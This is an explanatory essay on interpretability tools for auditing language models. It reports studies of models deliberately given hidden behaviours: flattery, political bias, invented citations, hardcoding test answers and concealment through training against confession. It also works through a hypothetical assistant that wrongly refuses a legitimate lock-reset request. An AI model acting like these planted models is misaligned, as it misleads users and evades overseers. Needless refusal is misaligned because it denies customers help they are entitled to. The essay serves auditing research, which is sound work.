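A single game is weak evidence about which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. They made four versions of each, 56 models in all. Half of the models learned from example conversations, and half from documents describing the behaviour. The researchers then gave every model either weaker or stronger training against confessing.

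An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The table shows its overall success rate with some of these sets of tools.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's side of the chat, with a helper model | 53.2% |
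| Choosing how the answer begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. In text completion, for example, the model continues raw text without the chat format, and may reveal things that it hides when it responds as an assistant. The whole gain comes from the helper model, which wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the results. An agent working without the helper often didn't do this, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used the tool.

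Tools that use the model's internals helped only on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best, and SAEs helped little on any type of model.

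SAEs did help in one case. A model was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation but showed this only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the tools that had a helper model. Comparing the SAE only with plain chat would therefore have overstated its usefulness.

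Even when a tool provides the right evidence, the agent may not find the answer. One model hardcodes the answers to test cases when it cannot solve a programming problem. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Tools can also waste the agent's time. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued those instead.

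### Secret words in the difference between two models

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can subtract it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, run the same prompt through both models and give the verbalizer the difference at one token,

$$\Delta = h^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h^{\text{original}}$$

Whatever the two models represent in the same way, including most of the prompt, cancels out. What fine-tuning added should remain.

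The verbalizer was trained only on whole activations, so it might not have been able to describe the difference between two of them. The researchers tested this with analogies. If the verbalizer can describe such differences, its text for the activation of "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should mention "queen". Across four open models, it named the expected word in 80–87% of verbalizations and hardly ever mentioned the subtracted one.

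They then tried secret-word models, 20 for each of the four originals. The difference revealed the word for most of them. Reading worked best at tokens before the user's message, so the auditor doesn't need to ask a question. Most secret words came up far more often for their own model than for the others. The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which appeared in the verbalizer's output for nearly every model.

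Extra training helped one verbalizer considerably. The researchers rewarded it for naming the secret words of six models and tested it on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of verbalizations that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of wrong secret words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

A broad trait is harder to recover than a word. A judge graded each method's description of how three models had been fine-tuned on bad advice, on a scale from 1 to 5. The NLA averaged 2.67, an activation oracle 3.18, and an older, training-free method based on activation differences 3.55. An agent that could only ask the models a few questions scored 1.80. The NLA's texts tended to open with a description of genre, such as "Blog-style article tone", and the judge treated this as the main finding.

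### Why Gemma gets a random number wrong

All these models have something planted in them. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the tools also explain the behaviour of ordinary models. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and picks out unexpected behaviour. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 then makes different edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

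In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which returns

`Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`

`randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. `Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, so the part before the plus sign is a whole number from 0 to 9, and the function then adds 2. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent changed only the parameter names, from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the parameter names instead of working through the arithmetic.

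Each edit like this becomes a claim that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they drop everything in between. The renaming changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. With batches of 30, chance alone can easily shift the difference by 10 points, so it is sensible to leave a gap between the thresholds. The false claims are plausible too, since the agent had considered each idea worth testing.

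A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the original transcript and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It uses either the transcript alone or the transcript plus up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
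|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either. Karvonen and colleagues tried varying the number of calls and tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but neither helped.

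The predictor could read the model's internals but could not change them or the prompt. This restriction was unavoidable because the right answer is the result of an experiment on the prompt. A predictor that could edit the prompt would run that experiment, and steering or patching would come close to doing the same. But the restriction also excludes the kind of evidence that made the Dallas result convincing, so the test measures what someone can learn by reading activations and does not measure what interventions would add.

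### Descriptions without causes

The tools did change the predictor's answers. The NLA reversed 16% of its answers on true claims and 10% on false ones, and more than four-fifths of these reversals were to "this edit won't matter". Accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, for a net loss of about two points.

Some of the reversals were well founded. Gemma had recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The verbalizations did not mention which models can generate text, so the predictor correctly judged that the reminder would have no effect.

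In another case, Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user had not named one. It chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The verbalizations mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. With these verbalizations, the predictor predicted that changing the default would make no difference, but the change stopped Gemma from choosing that channel. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

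The predictor needed a statement that one thing caused another. A judge read the verbalizations for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement of the cause for only three, or 0.6%. Reading every token in the transcript raised this to only 1.2%, so choosing better tokens would hardly have helped. The verbalizations usually mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the link between them.

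This is unsurprising, because an NLA is rewarded for reconstructing one activation. A description such as "The user is asking about a range" helps with that, but a counterfactual such as "With other parameter names, the answer would be different" is about a run that never took place and may help very little. Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying a state and explaining what it does predicts much the same result.

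Weaker hints were more common. A second judge found some support for the claimed cause in 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But the predictor could already get nearly all of this information from the transcript, and adding the hints raised its AUC by only 0.001.

### What could explain the contrast

Karvonen and colleagues point to how researchers make the models used in auditing games. Narrow fine-tuning leaves something in the activations that the prompt doesn't account for. With a secret-word model, an investigator can often find the word by looking at which concepts are active as the reply begins and picking one that appears nowhere in the conversation. This method doesn't help with the `randomNum` error, because the misleading names are in the prompt, along with hundreds of other details that could have caused the error.

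The secret words also showed up before the user had written anything, so the trace is there whatever the conversation is about. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports that the changes in behaviour from fine-tuning are concentrated along a dominant direction in the difference between the two models' weights. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removes most of the trace from the activations, which suggests that the trace comes from training on one narrow subject rather than from the hidden behaviour itself.

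Nobody planted the Russian replies from Claude Opus 4.6 on purpose, but they fit the same pattern, because the verbalizations mentioned Russian before any obvious cue in the prompt. Whether the tools help may therefore depend on whether the cause of a behaviour leaves something in the activations that a reader cannot find in the text, rather than on whether the behaviour was planted.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the NLA was needed even there. They described the language switching to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked each model ten times for five hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty translated data among its first three guesses all ten times, and Claude Opus 4.5 six times. The experimenters knew the answer when they wrote the description, which may have made it easier to guess. Still, an investigator could have had the right idea on a short list without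 reading any activations, in which case the NLA's contribution was a reason to check that idea first.

Another possibility is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, as Bazzani and Mossing suggested after their test with misleading hints. A training experiment by Karvonen and colleagues also suggests this. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits on its own behaviour, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen. Qwen should have done better if it could use information from its own internal state, but the two models did equally well. They also did equally well when the roles were reversed.

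This can't be the full explanation, because Denamganaï's probe found such information in activations. Qwen's failure to outperform Llama is also weak evidence, since other researchers found an advantage for the same pair of models on a narrower task. For causes as varied as CHIVE's, nobody yet knows whether the information is missing or the tools fail to reveal it.

The test may be a poor stand-in for real audits. Anyone who can run the model can get the answer by trying the edit, so a tool that predicted the answer would save little work. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but argue that tools matter most when their answers can't be checked any other way, such as when a model may be aware of a test without saying so. They also argue that failure on questions with known answers is a bad sign for those cases.

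The choice of questions puts the tools at a disadvantage. Claude proposed every claim after reading prompts and responses, and the researchers kept only behaviour with a clear cause that an edit to the prompt could expose. Such causes are the easiest for a good reader to find in the transcript. A motive that the model never mentions and that no simple edit would reveal is unlikely to be included in the test. Still, the predictor got about a quarter of the claims wrong from the transcript alone, so a tool could have improved on it, though perhaps not on every claim, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

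On this evidence, I expect the tools to be more useful to an investigator looking for an unknown quirk than to one who has a transcript and wants to know what in the prompt caused the answer.

### Who grades the investigator?

Each of these results depends on how the researchers judged whether an investigator was right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose an auditor that didn't know about the original game, which was a good precaution. The older grading rules gave too little credit to agents that found the cause inside the model rather than in its training data, so they added a clause for such evidence. They tuned the grader against 22 reports that two of the researchers had marked by hand, then made no further changes to it. The new clause seems reasonable, but it favours agents with an NLA, and the win rates are not comparable with the earlier 13% and 42%.

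AuditBench counts one right guess in ten as a success and doesn't penalize the nine wrong ones. In a real audit, somebody would have to follow up all ten. CHIVE's true and false labels come from running the model again, so they don't depend on anyone's judgment of an explanation. Judgment still affects which claims are in the test, because the researchers kept only the cases that language models scored highly for how well the experiments supported the explanation and how concrete the proposed cause was.

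Comparing an agent's explanation with a published one also has problems. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what individual parts of a model do. They tested it on six tasks that researchers had already analysed, and its answers agreed fairly well with the published ones. But a simpler system that interpreted a fixed set of results in one pass, without running experiments, did about as well as the agent, which averaged 14 tool calls per part.

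One reason may be that Opus 4.1 could produce some of the answers without experiments. Haklay and colleagues found signs that it had memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could guess others from superficial clues. Both systems would then score well whether or not their experiments were informative.

The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time, so an agent would lose marks for correctly rejecting that description. Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human answer. If an agent describes two parts of a model as doing the same job, swapping them should have little effect on the model's output.

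## Choosing a tool for a question

Editing a prompt and running the model again usually takes much less work than reading its activations, and it often gives a clearer answer. Some questions require looking inside the model, such as which intermediate steps led to an answer, or what information it represents internally but leaves out of its output. The table gives a suggested starting point for seven common questions. A claim is ready to test only once a researcher can fill in the last column for it.

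| Question | First tool | Independent check | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What might be going on here? | Guesses from a strong language model that has read the transcript, then an NLA or SAE for ideas the text doesn't suggest | Prompt edits, or a search of the training data | Removing the suspected cause leaves the behaviour unchanged |
| Is this known concept present? | A linear probe | New text on other subjects | The probe does no better than chance on the new text |
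| Which inputs activate this feature? | A label based on both weak and strong activating text | New text that includes close negatives | The feature is often inactive on text that fits the label, or active on text that doesn't |
| Does it change the output? | Ablation, or steering at several strengths | Equally large edits to unrelated features | The unrelated edits change the output just as much |
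| Which path produced this answer? | An attribution graph | Swapping or removing an intermediate step in the original model | The answer doesn't change as the path predicts |
| Why does the model behave this way in general? | Prompt edits on many different prompts | A search of the training data and, if possible, retraining without the suspect data | The effect disappears on new prompts, or the retrained model behaves the same way |
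| What did fine-tuning change? | A comparison of activations before and after, using an NLA or SAE | The same comparison for a model fine-tuned on something else | The same difference appears whatever the fine-tuning data |

Negative results need careful interpretation. When a linear probe fails to find information, the information may still be there in a form the probe can't read. When an ablation or swap has no effect, a backup component may have taken over.

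### Known and unknown concepts

Suppose a company wants to flag messages in which a customer mentions a medical problem. It knows the concept in advance and can label examples, so it should start with a linear probe. The probe estimates the probability that the concept is present in an activation $h$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training finds the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ that best fit the labelled examples. Using the probe takes one multiplication and one addition per entry of $h$.

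An SAE has to beat this baseline, but it usually doesn't on known concepts. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a test by Kantamneni and colleagues with 113 yes-or-no tasks for Gemma 2 9B, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using SAE features did no better than those using the original activations, even when the examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. This makes sense because an SAE computes its features from the activation, so it can't add information.

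SAE features and ordinary probes should be compared under the same conditions. Some studies found an advantage for SAE features combined across all the tokens of a text, but Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this advantage shrank once the ordinary probe could combine tokens too. They recommend giving both methods the same number of labels. For changing a model's behaviour, they recommend trying a direction computed directly from the activations before using an SAE.

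SAEs can instead find unknown concepts. Peng and colleagues give the example of a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researcher runs an SAE on thousands of headlines, finds the features whose strengths predict clicks, and reads their labels. One label might be "surprise", a familiar concept that nobody had thought to test.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that an SAE will find what an auditor needs. An unknown quirk is an unknown concept, yet SAEs helped little in finding such quirks in AuditBench. An SAE makes the most sense when one dictionary will be used for many questions, or when there is too much text to read with an NLA.

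### Cheaper ways to get an answer

Prompt edits, the method behind CHIVE, work best when the suspected cause is something in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to know why a model had invented a file name for a tool call. The system prompt included an instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing, a result that didn't require reading any activations.

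A strong language model can often supply the hypotheses. The two older Claude models that guessed the cause of the Russian replies were also tested on three other behaviours from the NLA paper, and they guessed the cause within three guesses in at least 80% of attempts. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that 10 to 100 guesses would include a roughly correct one for almost any unexpected behaviour. If so, deciding which guess is right is harder than producing the guesses.

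Researchers can also ask the model, as long as they treat its answer as one more guess. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of prompt edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because many of the confident, specific claims in the explanations were wrong.

Searching the training data can explain behaviour that editing the prompt would not. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes kept writing 48 as the answer to a problem, although its own working gave 24, because it had memorised the problem with the wrong answer during training. Outside researchers can rarely do such searches because most developers keep their training data private. Olmo 3 is an exception because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the model's training data.

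### What the tools cost

| Tool | Cost to set up | Cost to use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edits | Almost nothing | $1–2 per investigation, plus the cost of running the model |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | Negligible |
| SAE | About 7 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model (a rough estimate) | About 3% more computation per token |
| NLA | 576 GPU-hours for Gemma 3 27B, plus the warm start | 130–500 generated tokens per activation |
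| Attribution graph | A trained transcoder | One to two hours of a practised reader's time, plus testing |

Karvonen and colleagues reported the cost of using prompt edits with Claude Opus 4.6 as the investigator. A thorough investigation cost $1.90, including $0.75 for five separate checks of the conclusion, though they think one would probably be enough. A lighter version with ten replies per edit cost $0.90. Using an open model as the investigator reduced the cost by more than 90%.

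The SAE figures assume activations with 4,096 entries and a dictionary of 65,536 features. The encoder then needs about 270 million multiplications per activation, compared with roughly 8 billion for the model to process a token. Training the SAE on 500 million tokens takes about $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, most of them to run the language model and collect activations. An H100 GPU at 40% of its peak speed would take about seven hours. Using a larger model or dictionary, or covering every layer, takes more compute.

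Fraser-Taliente and colleagues spent 1.5 days on 16 H100s training the NLA for Gemma 3 27B, which raised its FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that costs about $1,700. Their NLA verbalizers write about 500 tokens per activation, so reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. They consider it impractical to do this for longer transcripts.

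Most tokens aren't worth reading. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used the released open models to generate 4.7 million verbalizations, averaging 130 tokens each. They searched these for mentions of a threat, such as an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a document. They also trained a simple ranking that used only a token's position and its role in the chat. On three of four datasets, reading the top-ranked 5% of tokens achieved 95.8% of the success rate of reading all of them. Within each dataset, the threat was always in the same part of the conversation, so the ranking would probably help less in a real audit.

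Another way to save money is to average the activations over a window of text and verbalize the average. Bazzani and Mossing tried this with Qwen3-8B and found that the best window size depends on the auditor's target. A secret word became harder to recover as the window grew, because it shows up mostly at one token, where the assistant's turn begins. They also gave the model clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it silently invented the missing information. In those cases, wider windows revealed the invention more often, until they extended beyond the invented passage.

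### Open tools

Gemma 3 27B is a good model to start with, because it has a released NLA, an activation oracle and Google's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. Qwen3-8B also has all three kinds of tool and takes much less compute to run.

Anthropic released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. These NLAs read layers 20, 32, 41 and 53 respectively, according to Blasi Núñez and colleagues. Neuronpedia hosts the NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, so anyone can try them in a browser. Its API also provides verbalizations, with a default limit of 120 requests per hour and 16 tokens per request, which is enough to cover every token of a 1,900-token transcript in an hour. Anthropic's training code is public, as is Bazzani and Mossing's code for Qwen3-8B.

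In May 2026, Neuronpedia added middle-layer SAEs for Qwen 3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen 3.5 models from 2 to 27 billion, and Olmo 3 32B. Researchers can use Circuit Tracer to make attribution graphs for small open models. Karvonen and colleagues have released their code for prompt-edit investigations, which works with any model a researcher can sample from.

A company that has fine-tuned one of these models may not need a new NLA. Blasi Núñez and colleagues reused the released NLAs on lightly fine-tuned models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest. They also define an activation shift, which shows how far fine-tuning has moved an activation:

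$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{MSE}(h^{\text{fine-tuned}},\ h^{\text{original}})}{\sigma^2}$$

Here MSE is the mean squared difference between the two models' activations at the same token, after scaling both to the same length, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original model's activations on neutral prompts. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as activations typically vary across neutral prompts. A shift that large is a good reason to check the reconstruction before trusting the text.

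### Worked example: a refused support request

A hypothetical company sells smart locks and runs its support assistant on Gemma 3 27B. A customer writes: "I've just moved in and the previous owner's code is still on my front door. How do I wipe it and set my own?" The assistant says it can't help, although it answers most other questions about resetting codes. The company wants to know why it refuses this one. All the numbers below are invented.

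To measure the behaviour, the researcher samples 30 replies and asks one question about each, "Does the reply decline to give the reset steps?" The assistant declines in 24 of them.

**Collect hypotheses from text.** A strong language model reads the transcript and offers several explanations:

- The request sounds like a break-in.
- The word "wipe" sounds destructive.
- The assistant is misapplying a line in the system prompt that says "Never share another customer's information."

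The researcher then runs the NLA's verbalizer eight times on the token that opens the assistant's turn. Six of the texts mention another customer's privacy and none mention burglary. One refers to a product manual that isn't in the prompt, and the researcher ignores it.

The verbalizer may just be repeating the system prompt. Torrielli and colleagues had this problem with prompts that told a model to protect an access code. Verbalizations seemed to describe an attack even when there was none, because the model was following its instructions. The researcher therefore runs the verbalizer with the same system prompt on a reset question that the assistant does answer. Only one of eight texts mentions privacy, so privacy is worth testing as the cause.

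**Edit the prompt.** Changing "wipe" to "delete" leaves 23 refusals out of 30, which rules out that word as the main cause. Next, the researcher varies the privacy line and the mention of a previous owner independently:

| Refusals out of 30 | "the previous owner's code" | "an old code" |
|---|---|---|
| With the privacy line | 24 | 5 |
| Without the privacy line | 3 | 2 |

The assistant refuses often only when both are present. If it had mistaken the request for a break-in, removing the privacy line should have made little difference, so this result is strong evidence against that explanation. As a control, the researcher replaces the privacy line with a sentence of similar length about opening hours. The assistant then refuses 4 times, so the privacy line's effect comes from its meaning rather than its length.

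The company could stop investigating here, rewrite the line to say that owners may remove old codes from their own locks, and test the new version. Investigating further makes sense only if the company wants to know what happens inside the model, for example because it plans to monitor for the same mistake across many products.

The researcher writes 40 pairs of requests that differ only in whether they mention a previous owner, and looks for SAE features that are more active on the refused version. One of these features is labelled "confidential personal information". The researcher should test it on similar text that contains no such information, such as "a private beach" or a customer asking about their own code. Even if the feature passes, the researcher should also train a linear probe on labelled requests for monitoring. If the probe detects the mistake better than the feature does,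 the company should use the probe.

**Intervene, with controls.** The researcher now subtracts the feature's contribution on 60 new lock requests that played no part in choosing it:

| Edit | Refusals out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 47 |
| Editing procedure with no change | 47 |
| Remove an unrelated feature of similar strength | 46 |
| Remove the "confidential personal information" feature | 25 |

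The feature affects refusals, and neither the editing procedure nor the size of the edit explains the drop. If removing the unrelated feature had also cut refusals to about 25, the claim would have failed. The remaining 25 refusals suggest that other features affect refusals too. The researcher should repeat the control with several unrelated features.

The researcher also tests requests that the assistant should refuse, such as a request for a neighbour's phone number. Removing the feature reduces refusals of these requests from 60 out of 60 to 44. The company shouldn't use the ablation as its fix, because the feature also helps protect customers.

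**Word the claim.** Joshi and colleagues happen to use refusal as their own example of matching claims to evidence. Even an intervention that changes how often a model refuses, they point out, doesn't show that the researcher has found the only mechanism, or that the effect would carry over to new kinds of prompt. For the lock company, this gives:

| Evidence | Supported | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
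| The feature is more active on refused requests | "The feature's activity is associated with refusal on these requests." | "The model thinks the customer is asking for private data." |
| Removing the feature lowers refusals | "Removing this feature reduced refusals from 47 to 25 out of 60." | "This feature controls refusal." |
| Removing the privacy line lowers refusals | "The line causes most refusals of this request." | "The line causes the assistant's unnecessary refusals." |

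Overstatement of this kind seems to be common. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence showed. The exact figure isn't reliable, because language models did most of the classifying and the share ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Joshi and colleagues are themselves inconsistent about the word "encodes", which they count as a claim about mechanism in their survey but as a claim about association in their checklist for researchers. It is safer to write what the experiment measured.

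Researchers following the checklist also list the explanations they haven't ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim stops applying. A customer who complains about one refusal raises a narrower question, because an average over 30 replies doesn't show what caused that refusal. The company can rerun the conversation with the same random seed and only the privacy line removed. If the assistant then answers, the refusal depended on that line.

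For the general question, the company could write:

> With the current system prompt, the assistant refused this lock-reset request in 24 of 30 replies. Removing the line about other customers' information reduced refusals to 3 of 30. On 60 similar requests, removing one feature that activates on confidential personal information cut refusals from 47 to 25, while removing an unrelated feature had almost no effect. Other features probably contribute to the refusals. All the requests were in English and concerned one product.
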